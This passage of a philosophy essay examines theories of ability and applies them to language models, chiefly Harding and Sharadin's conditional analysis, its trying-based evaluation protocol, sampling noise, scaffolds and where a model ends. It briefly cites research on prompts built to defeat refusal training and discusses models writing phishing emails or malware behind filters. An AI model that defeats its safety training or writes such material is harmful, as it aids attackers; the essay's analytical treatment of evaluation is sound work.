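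She chooses intentions over wanting and trying. Wanting to dance is too weak, because people who want to dance may want to sleep even more, and their staying in bed doesn't count against their ability to dance. Trying is arguably an action, so we would have to ask what it is to be able to try. An intention, as she understands it, is a mental state that typically sets off an action but isn't itself an action.

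Context determines which situations are relevant. As on Kratzer's view, general and specific abilities differ in which facts we hold fixed. For general ability, we hold fixed the agent's stable features, some of which aren't intrinsic. A priest's ability to baptise, for example, depends partly on social practices. The wind that spoils one putt is absent from most of the relevant situations, so it barely affects the rate of success. If we hold every fact fixed and the world is deterministic, only the actual situation is left, and the rate is 100% or 0%. In this strictest sense, Austin couldn't have holed the putt he missed, though he would again deny this.

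The context also determines what proportion is high enough. Suppose two pianists, Nadia and Otto, intend to play the same nocturne. Nadia gets to the end in 90% of the relevant situations and Otto in 60%. Friends planning a party might be content with 50%, so they can truly say that both are able to play it. A ballet teacher who can't have the music stop might require 80%, and by that standard only Nadia is able to play it.

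Because the rate can be higher or lower, ability comes in degrees, and Nadia's is the more reliable. But Otto may play better when he does finish. To allow for this, Jaster gives each performance a value between 0 and 1. She then combines R, the proportion of successes, with A, which in the simplest version is the average value over all the relevant situations, with failures counting as 0:

SR = (m × R) + (n × A)

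The weights m and n reflect how much reliability and quality matter in the context. Suppose each of Nadia's complete performances is worth 0.5 and each of Otto's 0.9:

| | Nadia | Otto |
|---|---|---|
| R | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| A | 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.60 × 0.9 = 0.54 |
| SR if only reliability matters (m = 1, n = 0) | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| SR if only quality matters (m = 0, n = 1) | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| SR if both matter equally (m = n = 0.5) | 0.675 | 0.57 |

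With a threshold of 0.5, a record producer who cares only about quality would say that Otto can play the nocturne and Nadia can't. Jaster offers the formula as a toy model, and its flaw is that reliability still counts even when m is 0, because each of Otto's failures lowers A. A producer who has time for many takes would do better to compare the pianists' best performances, which Jaster also allows.

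Like Mandelkern and colleagues' two-thirds threshold, the view gives the right results for Kenny's cards. It can also count Bolt as able to run 9.58 seconds if the threshold is very low. But a hopeless darts player might hit the bullseye as often as Bolt ran that time, and we don't call her able to hit it. The threshold must therefore depend on the act as well as on the speaker's purposes, and the formula doesn't determine how.

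### Agents that could never form the intention

Jaster tests the view on Betty and on a brainwashed cult member who can't form the intention to leave. If we hold the coma fixed, there are no relevant situations where Betty intends to raise her arm. I is then 0 and P/I is undefined, so no proportion is high enough and Betty lacks the ability. Someone in a straitjacket also lacks it, but because P is 0 while I is above 0. If we let the coma vary, Betty keeps her general ability. Defenders of the conditional analysis had to add a requirement about being able to try, but the corresponding requirement follows from Jaster's definition.

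The cult member is a harder case than Jaster suggests. When somebody stays out of the water because she doesn't feel like swimming, we usually say that she could have swum, and Jaster explains this by letting the swimmer's motives vary. But brainwashing works through the cult member's motives, and if we let those vary too, the account implies that she is able to leave. The obvious reason for treating the two differently is that the swimmer was able to intend to swim, whereas the cult member wasn't able to intend to leave, but that reason already relies on the notion of ability.

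A success rate also doesn't reflect how rarely the agent forms the intention. Suppose the brainwashing lapses in one in a thousand relevant situations, and the cult member then decides to leave and walks out. I and P are equal, so her success rate is 100%, the same as for a visitor who can leave whenever she likes. Jaster could exclude the lapse by holding the brainwashing fixed at full strength. Otherwise, the theory also needs to take into account how often the agent could form the intention.

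Even someone who can form the intention may do worse because of it. In one of Jaster's examples, Fred strains and goes flat when he intends to sing in tune, but sings in tune when he merely intends to sing. She therefore relaxes the definition so that the intention can be to do something other than A, provided that doing A in response to it counts as a success. She regards this as a weaker kind of ability, because Fred can't sing in tune on request.

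Hearts and ears have no intentions, so for them Jaster replaces the intention with a trigger. In general, S has the ability to do A if S does A in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations that contain a trigger to which doing A is a successful response. The trigger for hearing is a sound, and the trigger for an action is the intention, which makes the original definition a special case. The word "successful" separates abilities from other dispositions. A healthy heart has the ability to pump blood, but a diseased heart's tendency to fail is only a disposition. For Jaster, a response is successful if it serves an end that matters in the context, which may come from a biological function, a designer's purpose or people's interests. A toaster is able to toast bread because somebody designed it to. What something is able to do may therefore depend partly on what people want from it.

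### Views that give up the pattern

Vetter argues that dispositional theories go wrong because they tie the action to something else, either trying or success, which may be missing or trivially present. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her own theory treats an ability as a kind of potentiality. A disposition links a stimulus to a result, as when a glass breaks because something strikes it, but a potentiality is just a potential to do something. Vetter regards potentialities as more fundamental than facts about other possible worlds. The poet is no longer a problem for this theory, because she can have the potential to write a poem whether or not trying helps. But luck becomes a problem again, because potentialities obey the same logical principles as possibility. Anyone who hits the bullseye by a fluke had the potential to hit it, and anyone with the potential to draw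 a red or black card has either the potential to draw a red one or the potential to draw a black one. Vetter therefore has to explain Kenny's judgements by something other than the nature of potentiality.

Helen Steward distinguishes the one-way powers of objects from the two-way powers of agents. A fragile glass's power to break shows whenever the conditions for it arise, but an agent can use or not use her two-way powers at a given moment, even if we hold fixed everything that came before. This captures what Clarke found missing in the new dispositionalism, since it is up to the agent whether she uses such a power. But if determinism is true, the past allows only one outcome, so nobody has any two-way powers, and on Steward's account of action nobody ever acts. Her view also does little to explain skill. A novice and an expert at darts are equally free to throw or not to throw, so that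 freedom doesn't explain why only the expert is able to hit the bullseye.

John Maier explains general ability in terms of specific ability. He understands specific abilities as options, the acts open to an agent at a particular time, and a general ability as a certain pattern of options. The tennis player without a racquet is generally able to serve because she would have that option in many other situations. The account doesn't require her to try or intend anything. Someone may have the option of stealing a wallet in every shop she enters, even if she would never intend to. However, Maier denies that we can analyse options in terms of possible worlds, so he takes for granted what most of the other theories try to explain. He also needs a threshold for general ability. In a 2015 paper he required the option in a sufficient proportion of possible worlds, which leaves open what proportion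 is sufficient.

Lewis's late proposal explains ability as the absence of obstacles to basic actions. Like Clarke's view, it implies that a person is unable to act while something stands in her way. Unless ignorance counts as an obstacle, it also seems to imply that Maisy is able to open the safe, since nothing stops her fingers from dialling the right number. Lewis left his account of obstacles unfinished, and it remains unclear whether facts about other possible worlds could complete it. If an obstacle is defined as whatever would prevent the action, the account is circular in the way Austin pointed out.

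## Trying and succeeding in language models

Most of the theories so far connect ability with trying or intending, and it is far from obvious that a language model does either. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose an analysis that doesn't depend on settling this. On their conditional analysis of model abilities (CAMA), a model can do something, roughly, if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". "Tried" is in quotation marks because Harding and Sharadin don't assume that models are agents, and much of their paper discusses what could replace trying. CAMA is an account of general ability, not of success on a particular occasion.

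### Success under the best conditions

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can add two-digit numbers. She needs queries, such as the pair (23, 34), and a success condition, in this case that the output is the sum. A model can't process a bare pair, so she also needs a prompting strategy, a rule that turns each query into text, for example by putting the numbers into "What is x + y?" The prompting strategy and everything else around the model are background conditions, because Harding and Sharadin define the model as only the function that scores the possible next tokens.

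The crudest test would be to try one pair under one set of background conditions and go by the result. Harding and Sharadin derive three requirements from the flaws in this test, using the example of Kevin, who is trying to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. Kevin might get one vase right by luck, as a program that produces random text might get one sum right. They therefore require reliability: the more reliably a model succeeds, the stronger the evidence that it has the ability. They also require a distinction between competence and performance. A model shouldn't lose its ability because of a bad prompt, just as Kevin doesn't lose his in a badly lit room. Finally, they require non-coincidence. Kevin might be sorting the vases by how worn they are, and the forgeries might just happen to be the most worn. An account of ability should explain why such successes are not evidence of it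 and provide a way to identify them.

A simple view meets the first two requirements:

M can do A if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which M reliably does A across queries.

Harding and Sharadin suggest that most people who build and test models think of capabilities this way, though they don't survey anybody. They regard this view as a version of Lewis and Kratzer's possibility view, but it is stricter because a single success isn't enough.

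The simple view fails on non-coincidence because a prompting strategy can be any rule that turns queries into text. One such rule computes the sum and puts it in the prompt. For (23, 34) it produces "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?", and for (24, 34) it produces a prompt to output 58. Any model that can copy a number will get every sum right with this rule, so the simple view implies that it can add. Harding and Sharadin give only the prompt with 57 in it, which wouldn't refute the view by itself because a model that always outputs 57 gets nearly all other sums wrong.

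### An output directed at a task

Harding and Sharadin's solution is to add a conditional:

A model M can do A if and only if, under some set of background conditions, M reliably does A across queries when its output is "best explained by its being directed at" doing A.

When a prompt includes the answer to an addition problem, the best explanation for a correct output is that the model is repeating that answer, so the output is not evidence that the model can add.

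We often explain an action by its goal, as when we say that a woman is filling a kettle to make tea. Philosophers disagree about whether these explanations ultimately depend on causes such as beliefs and desires. Harding and Sharadin avoid this dispute by judging an explanation by how well it predicts behavior. If the woman is making tea and the kettle turns out to be broken, she will probably look for a saucepan. Similarly, "it is adding" is a good explanation of a model's output if it helps us predict what the model would output for other inputs.

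CAMA resembles Jaster's success view, except that Jaster considers all the relevant situations, while CAMA requires only that one set of background conditions be good enough. So under CAMA, a model that adds well with one exact wording of the prompt and badly with every other is able to add.

### What is 23 + 34?

To find out what an output is directed at, Harding and Sharadin propose a behavioural test. M's output y is directed at doing A if and only if:

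1. M's output changes in response to changes in the input that are relevant to A, and
2. M still outputs y after changes in the input that are irrelevant to A.

A language model can be trying to do a task even if its output is wrong. A model that always gave a sum one too high, such as 58 for 23 + 34 and 59 for 24 + 34, would be trying to add and failing.

For addition, replacing 23 with 24 is a relevant change, and replacing "+" with "plus" is an irrelevant one. Harding and Sharadin apply the test to three prompts, and these are the results they would expect:

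| Prompt | Output if 24 replaces 23 | Output if "plus" replaces "+" | Is the model trying to add? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What is 23 + 34?" | Changes to 58 | Stays at 57 | Yes |
| The same, after an order to output 57 whatever the question | Stays at 57 | Stays at 57 | No, it fails condition 1 |
| The same, after an order to output a random number between 50 and 60 | Probably changes | Probably changes | No, it fails condition 2 |

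We can check the rival explanations the same way. If the model is repeating the number in the instruction, its output should change when we replace that 57 with another number, and stay the same when we replace "output" with "say".

When the evaluator replaces 23 with 24, she must keep the instruction to output 57. If the prompting strategy changed it to 58, a model that only copied the number would appear to be adding. She must also avoid changes that don't affect the correct answer. For example, replacing 23 + 34 with 24 + 33 changes both numbers, but a perfect adder would still output 57.

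The random-number prompt may not work as Harding and Sharadin expect, because language models are bad at producing random numbers. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked Qwen3 for a random number from 1 to 100, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, and it answered 42 every time. In *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, Coronado-Blázquez (2025) also found that models often give predictable answers to such requests, and that the answers depend on the language of the prompt. So a model might keep answering 57 however we word the question, which would pass condition 2. But if it also kept answering 57 when we changed the numbers, it would fail condition 1, and the verdict would be correct for a different reason than Harding and Sharadin expect.

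A model that chooses at random could pass the test by luck. Suppose it picks from the eleven whole numbers from 50 to 60 and has just output 57. It has a 10/11 chance of outputting a different number after a relevant change, and a 1/11 chance of outputting 57 again after an irrelevant one, so it passes both conditions about 8% of the time. Adding a second irrelevant change lowers this to below 1%, so the evaluator should use several irrelevant changes.

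### Discarding the non-attempts

Harding and Sharadin turn the definition into a procedure for evaluating models:

1. Decide how to pose and score the task, and generate many queries.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, and carry out steps 3 and 4 for each.
3. Turn every query into an input and record the model's output.
4. Use a test chosen in advance, such as the behavioural test, to decide which outputs are directed at the task. Discard the rest.
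5. If there is a set of background conditions in which the model reliably succeeds on the remaining queries, conclude that it has the ability. If there is none, conclude that it lacks it.

This can reverse the ranking that a benchmark would give. Suppose we put 1,000 sums to a model using two different prompts:

| | Attempts | Correct answers | Correct, out of all 1,000 | Correct, out of attempts |
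|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 900 | 855 | 85.5% | 95% |
| Prompt 2 | 500 | 495 | 49.5% | 99% |

Prompt 1 would score higher on an ordinary benchmark. Under CAMA, prompt 2 is better evidence of what the model can do, because it shows how well the model adds when it is adding.

Harding and Sharadin use the same distinction to explain why some prompting techniques work. Few-shot prompting, which puts a few solved examples before the question, makes the model more likely to try the intended task. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets the model to write out intermediate steps, makes it more likely to succeed when it tries. They also think that training a model to refuse requests mostly affects how often it tries. In 2023, Zou and colleagues tested prompts designed to defeat such training. They scored the prompts by whether the model made a "reasonable attempt" at the harmful task, but they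 didn't define an attempt, which the behavioural test would at least do.

CAMA also affects how models should be compared. The same prompt may suit one model and handicap another, so Harding and Sharadin would give each model the prompt that works best for it. On the simple view, this would let a model succeed by copying, since the best prompt is one that contains the answer. Under CAMA, such a prompt doesn't help, because the protocol discards copied answers.

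### Slips and sampling noise

The behavioural test compares single outputs, but a model that samples its answers may give different outputs for the same input. This is a serious problem because most of the outputs that the test wrongly discards are mistakes.

Suppose a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" 60% of the time, and its wrong answers are so scattered that it hardly ever gives the same one twice. We record an output, reword the question once and look at the new output:

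1. In 60% of cases the first output is 57. The model repeats it after the rewording 60% of the time, so we keep 36% of all outputs.
2. In the other 40% the first output is wrong. The model almost never repeats it after the rewording, so we discard it as a non-attempt.
3. Nearly all the outputs we keep are therefore correct.

Changing the numbers doesn't alter this result, since the model will almost always give a different output in response. Under the protocol, a model that gets 60% of its sums right counts as an almost perfect adder. A system that solves a problem with a numerical answer once in twenty attempts would also count as almost perfect, because we would keep about one output in 400 and nearly all of those would be correct. Harding and Sharadin wanted to allow for failed attempts, but their test counts a failure as an attempt only if the model makes the same mistake again. Real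 models often repeat their mistakes, so the effect will usually be smaller. Setting the temperature to zero removes the sampling noise, but the same problem arises if a model's mistakes depend on the wording.

A better test would compare how probable each answer is before and after the change. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (Kunievsky and Evans, 2025) develops a similar test for whether models understand what users want. In its strictest definition, a model understands if two prompts with the same purpose always give the same probabilities for every response, and two prompts with different purposes never do. This definition gives the right results for addition. The model that succeeds at addition 60% of the time gives the same probabilities when the question is reworded and different ones when the numbers change, so it is trying to add. With the random-number prompt, replacing 23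 with 24 doesn't change the probabilities, so the model isn't trying to add.

Exactly equal probabilities are too much to ask, so Kunievsky and Evans also allow small differences, and they let an evaluator treat "three" and "3" as the same answer. To measure how far a model falls short, they divide the variance of its responses into three parts:

total variance = variance between purposes + variance between wordings of one purpose + variance between responses to one wording

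Sampling noise is the last part of the variance, and separating it keeps it from being confused with sensitivity to wording. The experiments covered five models from the LLaMA and Gemma families, using prompts reworded by translating them through a series of other languages and back into English. Purpose generally accounted for more of the variance in larger models, but the gains were uneven and often modest, and these models were also more sensitive to wording. If real models meet condition 2 only to a degree, a test that requires identical outputs will discard many genuine attempts.

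Comparing probabilities has its own drawback, because it classifies prompts rather than individual outputs. If a model adds half the time and refuses the other half, its probabilities still change with the numbers, so it passes the test. The evaluator then needs another way to remove the refusals before calculating how often the attempts succeed.

### When few attempts remain

Read literally, CAMA implies that a model can do almost anything it never tries to do. Suppose a model is given difficult theorems to prove, along with the order to output 57 whatever the question. If it obeys, it never tries to prove a theorem, so it never tries and fails. If the conditional "if it tries, it succeeds" is false only when the model tries and fails, then the conditional is true for every theorem. CAMA requires it to hold under only one set of background conditions, so the model would count as able to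 prove all the theorems.

Harding and Sharadin obviously don't intend this, and there are two ways to avoid it. One is to require that the model try at least sometimes, as Jaster's definition in effect does. The other is to read the conditional as being about what would happen if the model tried, so that a run without any attempts is no evidence either way. Step 5 of the protocol doesn't specify which to use.

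They do say that the result is less trustworthy the more outputs the evaluator has discarded. They also warn against ascribing an ability to a model that tries only on a very narrow range of queries. A model may try only when the task is easy. If it adds whenever the sum is below 20 and otherwise says that it doesn't know, all its attempts may succeed, but we have learned only that it can add small numbers.

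Searching for the best background conditions makes small samples more misleading. Suppose a model succeeds in 30% of its attempts whatever the prompt, and each prompt gives us only three attempts. The chance that all three succeed is 2.7% for any one prompt, but if we try a hundred prompts, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is about 94%. The remedy is to set a minimum number of attempts in advance and to test the best-scoring prompt again on new queries.

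### Models that never try

Harding and Sharadin consider an extreme case in which refusal training has made a model unable to try to write hate speech, whatever the prompt. They think we would want to say that the model had lost the ability. But it may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, although they aren't sure that this conditional has a definite truth value when "trying" means so little. Lehrer's example of the man with a phobia of red sweets raises the same problem.

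They answer that CAMA could, if necessary, adopt Mandelkern and colleagues' amendment and consider what would typically happen if the model tried any of its available actions. This would also help with models that do better when they approach a task indirectly. Suppose a model miscounts the letters in a word when we ask for the total, but gets the total right when we ask it to number the letters one by one. Numbering the letters is then an available action that leads to a correct count.

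This account depends on which actions are available to a language model. It treats an action as available in proportion to its probability. Given a fixed prompt and set of background conditions, that probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the outputs that would count as performing the action. If no text would count, as with lifting a box, the action isn't available. The actions therefore belong to the model and not to the person who writes the prompt.

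This avoids the circularity in Mandelkern and colleagues' account, because we can calculate or estimate a probability without knowing what the model is able to do. But unlike their account, it has trouble with guessing. Suppose a model is in Lizzie's position, but with only two buttons, and has to write "left" or "right". Each answer has a probability of 50%, so pressing the winning button is available to a high degree, and the model would win if it did so. The amended analysis therefore seems to imply that the model can win. Mandelkern and colleagues avoid this result by requiring knowledge.

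The proposal also needs a threshold for how available an action must be, because at any temperature above zero, even the perfectly trained model would probably have hate speech available to a minute degree. Once there is a threshold, the conditional may add little. Writing a correct solution is itself an action, and a system that succeeds once in twenty attempts has that action available to a degree of 5%. If the system wrote a correct solution, it would certainly have solved the problem, so whether it can solve the problem depends only on whether 5% meets the threshold.

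*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines capability more simply, by the probability of success alone. A task is beyond a model if that probability is effectively zero, and within its capability if the probability is high enough for the model to solve the task reliably with limited compute. This is easier to measure than CAMA, but it doesn't distinguish a model that tries and fails from one that doesn't try, and a prompt that supplies the answer would raise the probability as much as real skill would.

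### Looking inside the model

Some abilities produce the same behaviour, and Harding and Sharadin accept that their test can't tell them apart. Their example is really understanding language and being sensitive to which words tend to occur together. Addition is another example. A program that looked up the sums of two-digit numbers in a table of all 8,100 ordered pairs would pass the same tests as one that calculated them. The difference matters to somebody who wants to know whether the program could add longer numbers, though not to somebody who only wants correct sums.

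They also concede that condition 2 can't be tested on some tasks, because every change to the input is relevant. They mention translation, where any change to the source text may require a different translation. This seems too pessimistic, because the evaluator can keep the source text and reword the instruction, say from "Translate this into French" to "Put this into French". It is harder to decide which translations count as the same output, since a good translator may choose different words each time.

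The last limit Harding and Sharadin acknowledge is that behaviour never fully determines which explanation is best. We can assume a good deal about how people think, but we know much less about how models work. So the evaluator may have to look inside the model, and they suggest that researchers look for internal states that correspond to trying.

*Chatting with Bots* (2024) discusses some candidates called "function vectors", which Todd and colleagues reported in 2023. These are compact internal states that seem to represent a task, such as translating from English to Spanish or finding the opposite of a word. Altering them can make a model start or stop performing the task across a wide range of inputs, which suggests that they play part of the role that intentions play in people. A state like this for addition would solve the problem with slips. If it was active when the model output 58,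 we could count the output as a failed attempt even if the model never made that mistake again.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that we could identify an intention from internal states alone. We would first need to know how the model behaves across many contexts, to rule out other descriptions of the state. They seem right that behaviour has to come first, since researchers can only tell that a function vector is for translation because altering it affects how the model translates. But once researchers have established what a state does across many inputs, it could help to classify a single odd output, where the behavioural test is weakest.

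Researchers can also run a version of the same two-part test by altering a model's internal states. In *Competence-based Analysis of Language Models*, Davies, Jiang and Zhai train a probe, a small program that predicts some property of the input from those states, and use it to change how the model represents that property. A competent model's predictions should change if the property helps determine the right answer, and stay the same if it doesn't.

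### Replies and later uses

There seem to be few published responses to CAMA, and no detailed criticisms of it or evaluations that follow its full protocol. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, says that it "broadly corresponds" to what he calls capability-oriented evaluation, which tries to measure the factors that cause differences in test scores. For a model that navigates mazes, this might mean reporting the largest maze it can reliably solve instead of the percentage it solved. The correspondence is loose, because Burden's approach depends on how difficult each query is, which CAMA leaves out, and CAMA depends on separating attempts from non-attempts. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, adopt CAMA's definition in terms of trying, and its distinction between a model and its background conditions, as part of a general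 scheme for describing evaluations.

Harding and Sharadin advise evaluators to measure and report a model's propensity to try as well as its ability when it matters how often the model will actually do something. This advice is useful whether or not CAMA is correct. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) likewise treats measuring propensities as a separate task alongside measuring capabilities. For the model with the two addition prompts, an evaluator would report that with prompt 2 it tried half the sums and got 99% of those right. A reader could multiply these two figures to get the benchmark score of 49.5%, but could not work them out from that score alone.

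## What has the ability: the model, the system or the user

An evaluator who reports that a model got 99% of the sums it attempted right is attributing an ability to something that may not be an agent. She also has to decide what counts as part of that thing, since the results might be different if the software around the model gave it a calculator.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines abilities as powers of agents over actions, so a model that isn't an agent would have no abilities, only other kinds of powers. The entry acknowledges that this definition depends on what an action is, which is hard to say, and that borderline cases are likely. It also mentions a similarly strict view from Thomas Reid, who held in 1788 that we misapply active verbs when we say that the wind blows or the sea rages, because these expressions rest on mistaken ideas about where powers lie. Someone who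 agrees with Reid could object to "The model can add" for the same reason.

### Things that can't try

Ordinary English is less strict and ascribes abilities to things without minds. Kittle's examples, some from textbooks and news reports, include enzymes that are not able to digest certain proteins, a particle detector that physicists hoped would be able to find the Higgs boson, air that is able to hold more moisture when warmer, and an asteroid that can cause a mass extinction. Kittle concludes that we can talk this way about perhaps anything that causes changes in other things.

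These sentences are a problem for theories that explain ability in terms of trying. Mandelkern and colleagues explain what a lift is able to carry by treating its operator as the one who tries. Kittle replies that an asteroid may be able to cause a mass extinction even if nothing a human could try would make it do so. Mandelkern and colleagues could answer that "able" has its circumstantial reading here, as Mandelkern says of the black hole. But the more sentences we explain this way, the less we learn from the fact that "able" also sounds natural in a claim about a language model.

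Harding and Sharadin avoid taking sides. They assume only that a model can be the grammatical subject of an ability claim. They call language models non-agents for convenience, and say that their analysis would still apply if GPT-4 turned out to be an agent. Not every theory can be this neutral:

| Account of ability | What it requires of the subject | What follows for a language model |
|---|---|---|
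| Possibility (Lewis, Kratzer) | Nothing special | It applies directly, but it counts lucky outputs as abilities |
| Guarantee (Brown) | Actions that are open to it | We must say what its actions are, and sampling usually leaves none that guarantees success |
| Conditional and act conditional | Trying | They apply only if models try or something can stand in for trying |
| Disposition (Fara) | Trying | The same |
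| Success rate (Jaster) | An intention or another trigger | It applies either way, but the rate may differ |
| Potentiality (Vetter) | Nothing special | It applies directly, but luck is again a problem |
| Two-way power (Steward) | Being able to act or not, given the same past | A program whose past settles its output has no abilities |

To apply Jaster's view, imagine 100 relevant situations in which somebody asks a model for a phishing email. The model refuses in 80 of them and writes a convincing email in the other 20. If the model is an agent and refuses because it doesn't intend to write the email, only the 20 situations where it has the intention count, and its success rate is 100%. If it has no intentions and we treat the request as the trigger, all 100 situations count and the rate is 20%. So whether the model is able to write phishing emails may depend on whether it is an agent,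 unless we pick a narrower trigger, such as whatever internal state makes it comply.

Santorio offers an account that doesn't mention agency at all. It is meant to cover steel that is able to withstand a pressure of 100 tons, coal that is able to burn without smoke, and a patient who is able to process sugar very fast because of a drug. "S is able to do A" is true if two conditions hold:

1. S does A at some relevant possible world.
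2. At every relevant world where S does A, some state of S is causally sufficient for A, given suitable background circumstances.

If the second condition fails, the sentence is neither true nor false. Take an expert darts player. Let I be 1 if she intends to throw at the target, M be 1 if she makes the right movement, C be 1 if the circumstances are favourable, and T be 1 if she hits the target. Santorio describes her with two equations:

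M = I

T = min(C, M)

If C is 1, her intention is enough to make T equal 1. For a novice, M also depends on chance, so the intention isn't enough. This would explain why it sounds odd to say either that somebody with a lottery ticket is able to win or that she is unable to.

To apply this theory to a language model, we could replace the intention with the network's state after it has read the prompt. At temperature zero, that state is enough to produce the output. At higher temperatures the output also depends on a random draw, so the state alone isn't enough, and the model is like the novice. But if we count the random number generator as part of the subject, the subject's state is sufficient for everything it outputs, including flukes. A program that prints random symbols would then be able to translate *War and Peace*, as long as some relevant world contains the right random numbers. Santorio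 doesn't say in general which states of a subject count. Even with a theory that does without agency, we have to decide what belongs to the subject before we can determine what an AI system is able to do.

### Where the model ends

In Harding and Sharadin's strict sense, a language model only scores each possible next token. Producing text also requires a tokenizer, which cuts the input into tokens, and a procedure for choosing tokens from the scores. Harding and Sharadin leave out the hardware because people don't normally make claims about what GPT-4 can do on particular chips. Although the network was trained with the tokenizer, they count the tokenizer as a background condition, partly because researchers sometimes change it. In 2023 Mirchandani and colleagues found that language models did significantly better on a set of abstract reasoning puzzles when the input was cut up differently.

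Suppose we test whether "the model" can multiply eight-digit numbers, and get these results:

| What we are describing | What we measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The bare network | How often it makes the correct product the most probable answer | 3% |
| The network with a prompt to write out the steps, and fixed sampling settings | How often the text ends with the correct product | 60% |
| The system, which also has a calculator | How often it returns the correct product | 99% |
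| A person using the system, who sometimes mistypes a number | How often she gets the product she wanted | 95% |

Two people who disagree about whether the model can multiply may both be right, because they may be describing different rows. It would be a mistake to credit the network with the 99%, because the calculator does the multiplying. The network recognises the problem, passes on the numbers and reports the answer, which is a real ability but a different one from multiplying.

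Credit for an ability is harder to divide when a system calls its network repeatedly. Suppose the network from the system that solves a mathematics problem once in twenty attempts is put inside a scaffold that collects 100 attempts, checks the proofs with a program, and returns the first one that passes. If the attempts are independent, the new system succeeds 99.4% of the time. It would succeed only 5% of the time if the scaffold returned one of the 100 attempts at random, so most of the improvement comes from the checker. But the checker would be almost useless without the network. A program that chose tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would have a chance of one in 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ of writing any given proof of 1,000 tokens.

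A scaffold that returns the most common answer is less dependable than one with a checker. Suppose the problem has a numerical answer, which the network gets right about five times in 100 attempts. If hardly any wrong answer appears twice, the correct one will usually be the most common. But if the network gives the same wrong answer in 20% of its attempts, the scaffold will nearly always return that answer. Two networks that are equally accurate on single attempts can therefore give very different results in the same scaffold.

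One way to find out what each part contributes is to fix the input to a single step. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) does this for tasks that depend on earlier tasks, which it calls prerequisites. It defines three probabilities of success:

- **Natural capability:** the probability when the evaluator supplies no answers to the prerequisites.
- **Intrinsic capability:** the probability when she supplies correct answers to them.
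- **Resilience capability:** the probability when she supplies false ones.

Suppose a model has to read two values from a chart and subtract one from the other. If it succeeds 50% of the time unaided and 98% of the time when given the correct values, its weakness is in reading charts, and an accurate chart-reading tool should help a great deal. If the second figure is only 55%, such a tool would help very little. The model's success rate when given wrong values indicates how badly a faulty tool would mislead it. Calling the success rate with correct values "intrinsic" could be misleading, because it measures how well the model does one step with help on the others, and a high value doesn't mean that the model can do the whole task alone.

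Defining capability by performance alone doesn't establish whether the model, the system or the user has it. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a capability as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar test conditions, because a benchmark score also reflects choices about how to run the test. One advantage is that a single failure, perhaps caused by ambiguous wording or a program that misread the answer, doesn't count as a lack of capability. But a stable pattern can come from a calculator as well as from a neural network.

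### Whatever the testers never change

Harding and Sharadin propose treating a feature of the scaffold as part of the model to the extent that testers hold it fixed in all their evaluations of that model. They call this the fixed point perspective. On this view, a tokenizer that everybody uses when testing a network is part of the model, while a prompt that testers vary is part of the background conditions. When a scaffold becomes very complex, for example by chaining together many calls to a network, they think we should treat the result as a new model. They also count a network as a new model after further training, because this changes its numerical settings.

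The rule suits evaluation, but it makes the boundary depend on what testers do. Suppose every laboratory tests a network at the same temperature until one researcher tries a different one. The temperature then stops being part of the model and becomes a background condition, although the network has not changed. Harding and Sharadin can accept this, because they regard the choice of boundary as largely a convention that should serve the aims of evaluation. As with Jane and her bicycle, the abilities stay the same, but the sentence "The model can do this" is now about something else.

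A more practical difficulty is that testers may have different access. A company can run its network with or without the hidden instructions it puts before every user's message, while outside researchers always get the network with those instructions. Under the fixed point rule, the instructions are part of the model the outsiders test but not part of the one the company tests. If the two publish conflicting results under the same product name, readers will think they disagree, even though they tested different things.

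Chalmers's *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* argues that what we interact with is best understood as a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation, rather than as the abstract model or the hardware that runs it. Chalmers calls such entities quasi-agents, with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. This view would change some ability claims. Suppose a user invents a card game and explains the rules at the start of a conversation, and the chatbot then plays it well. The entity in that conversation can play the game, but the one in the next conversation, run by the same network, can't, because it hasn't been given the rules. In Harding and Sharadin's terms, there is one model throughout, and the rules are part of a prompt under which it plays well. Chalmers's view is useful for asking what a user can expect from the chatbot in front of her, but a company about to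 release a network needs to know what the network could do in any conversation.

### A perfect content filter

Companies often put filters around their models to block harmful requests or outputs. Real filters make mistakes, but Harding and Sharadin ask us to imagine one that never does. If the network generates malware, for example, the filter always stops it from reaching the user. They conclude that the system of network and filter is unable to produce malware, while the network keeps its general ability to do so. The filter masks that ability, as packing masks the fragility of a glass.

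Whether a filter masks an ability depends on where we draw the system's boundary. A glass in its packing is still fragile, though the parcel as a whole isn't. Similarly, a network behind a filter can still have the ability to write malware, while the deployed system, which includes the filter, lacks it. Under the fixed point rule, outside researchers who can never switch the filter off would have to count it as part of the model, and would conclude that "the model" can't write malware. Harding and Sharadin avoid this result only because they identify the model with the bare network.

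They add that the network lacks the ability in a more specific sense, which they call deployment-specific. Whether this is right depends on how we describe the act. If the filter works on outputs, the network may write the whole program before the filter deletes it. In that case the network can still write malware in that deployment but can't deliver it to the user. A filter that blocks the request before it reaches the network would prevent the writing too.

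A customer who will only use the filtered product needs to know what the whole system can do. Anyone worried that thieves might copy the network, or that the company might publish it, needs to know what the network can do alone, because the filter wouldn't go with it. Refusal training can produce the same behaviour as a filter, but it changes the network, so a thief would also get the effects of the training.

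A deployment can also give a system an ability that its network lacks in general. Harding and Sharadin's Kevin may have memorised which vases are Ming and which are forgeries without being able to judge a new one. An auctioneer who shows him only vases he has memorised can still employ him to detect forgeries. Similarly, some customer-service systems let people choose from a fixed menu of questions. A model that has memorised the answers can answer every question on the menu, though it might fail if a customer typed her own.

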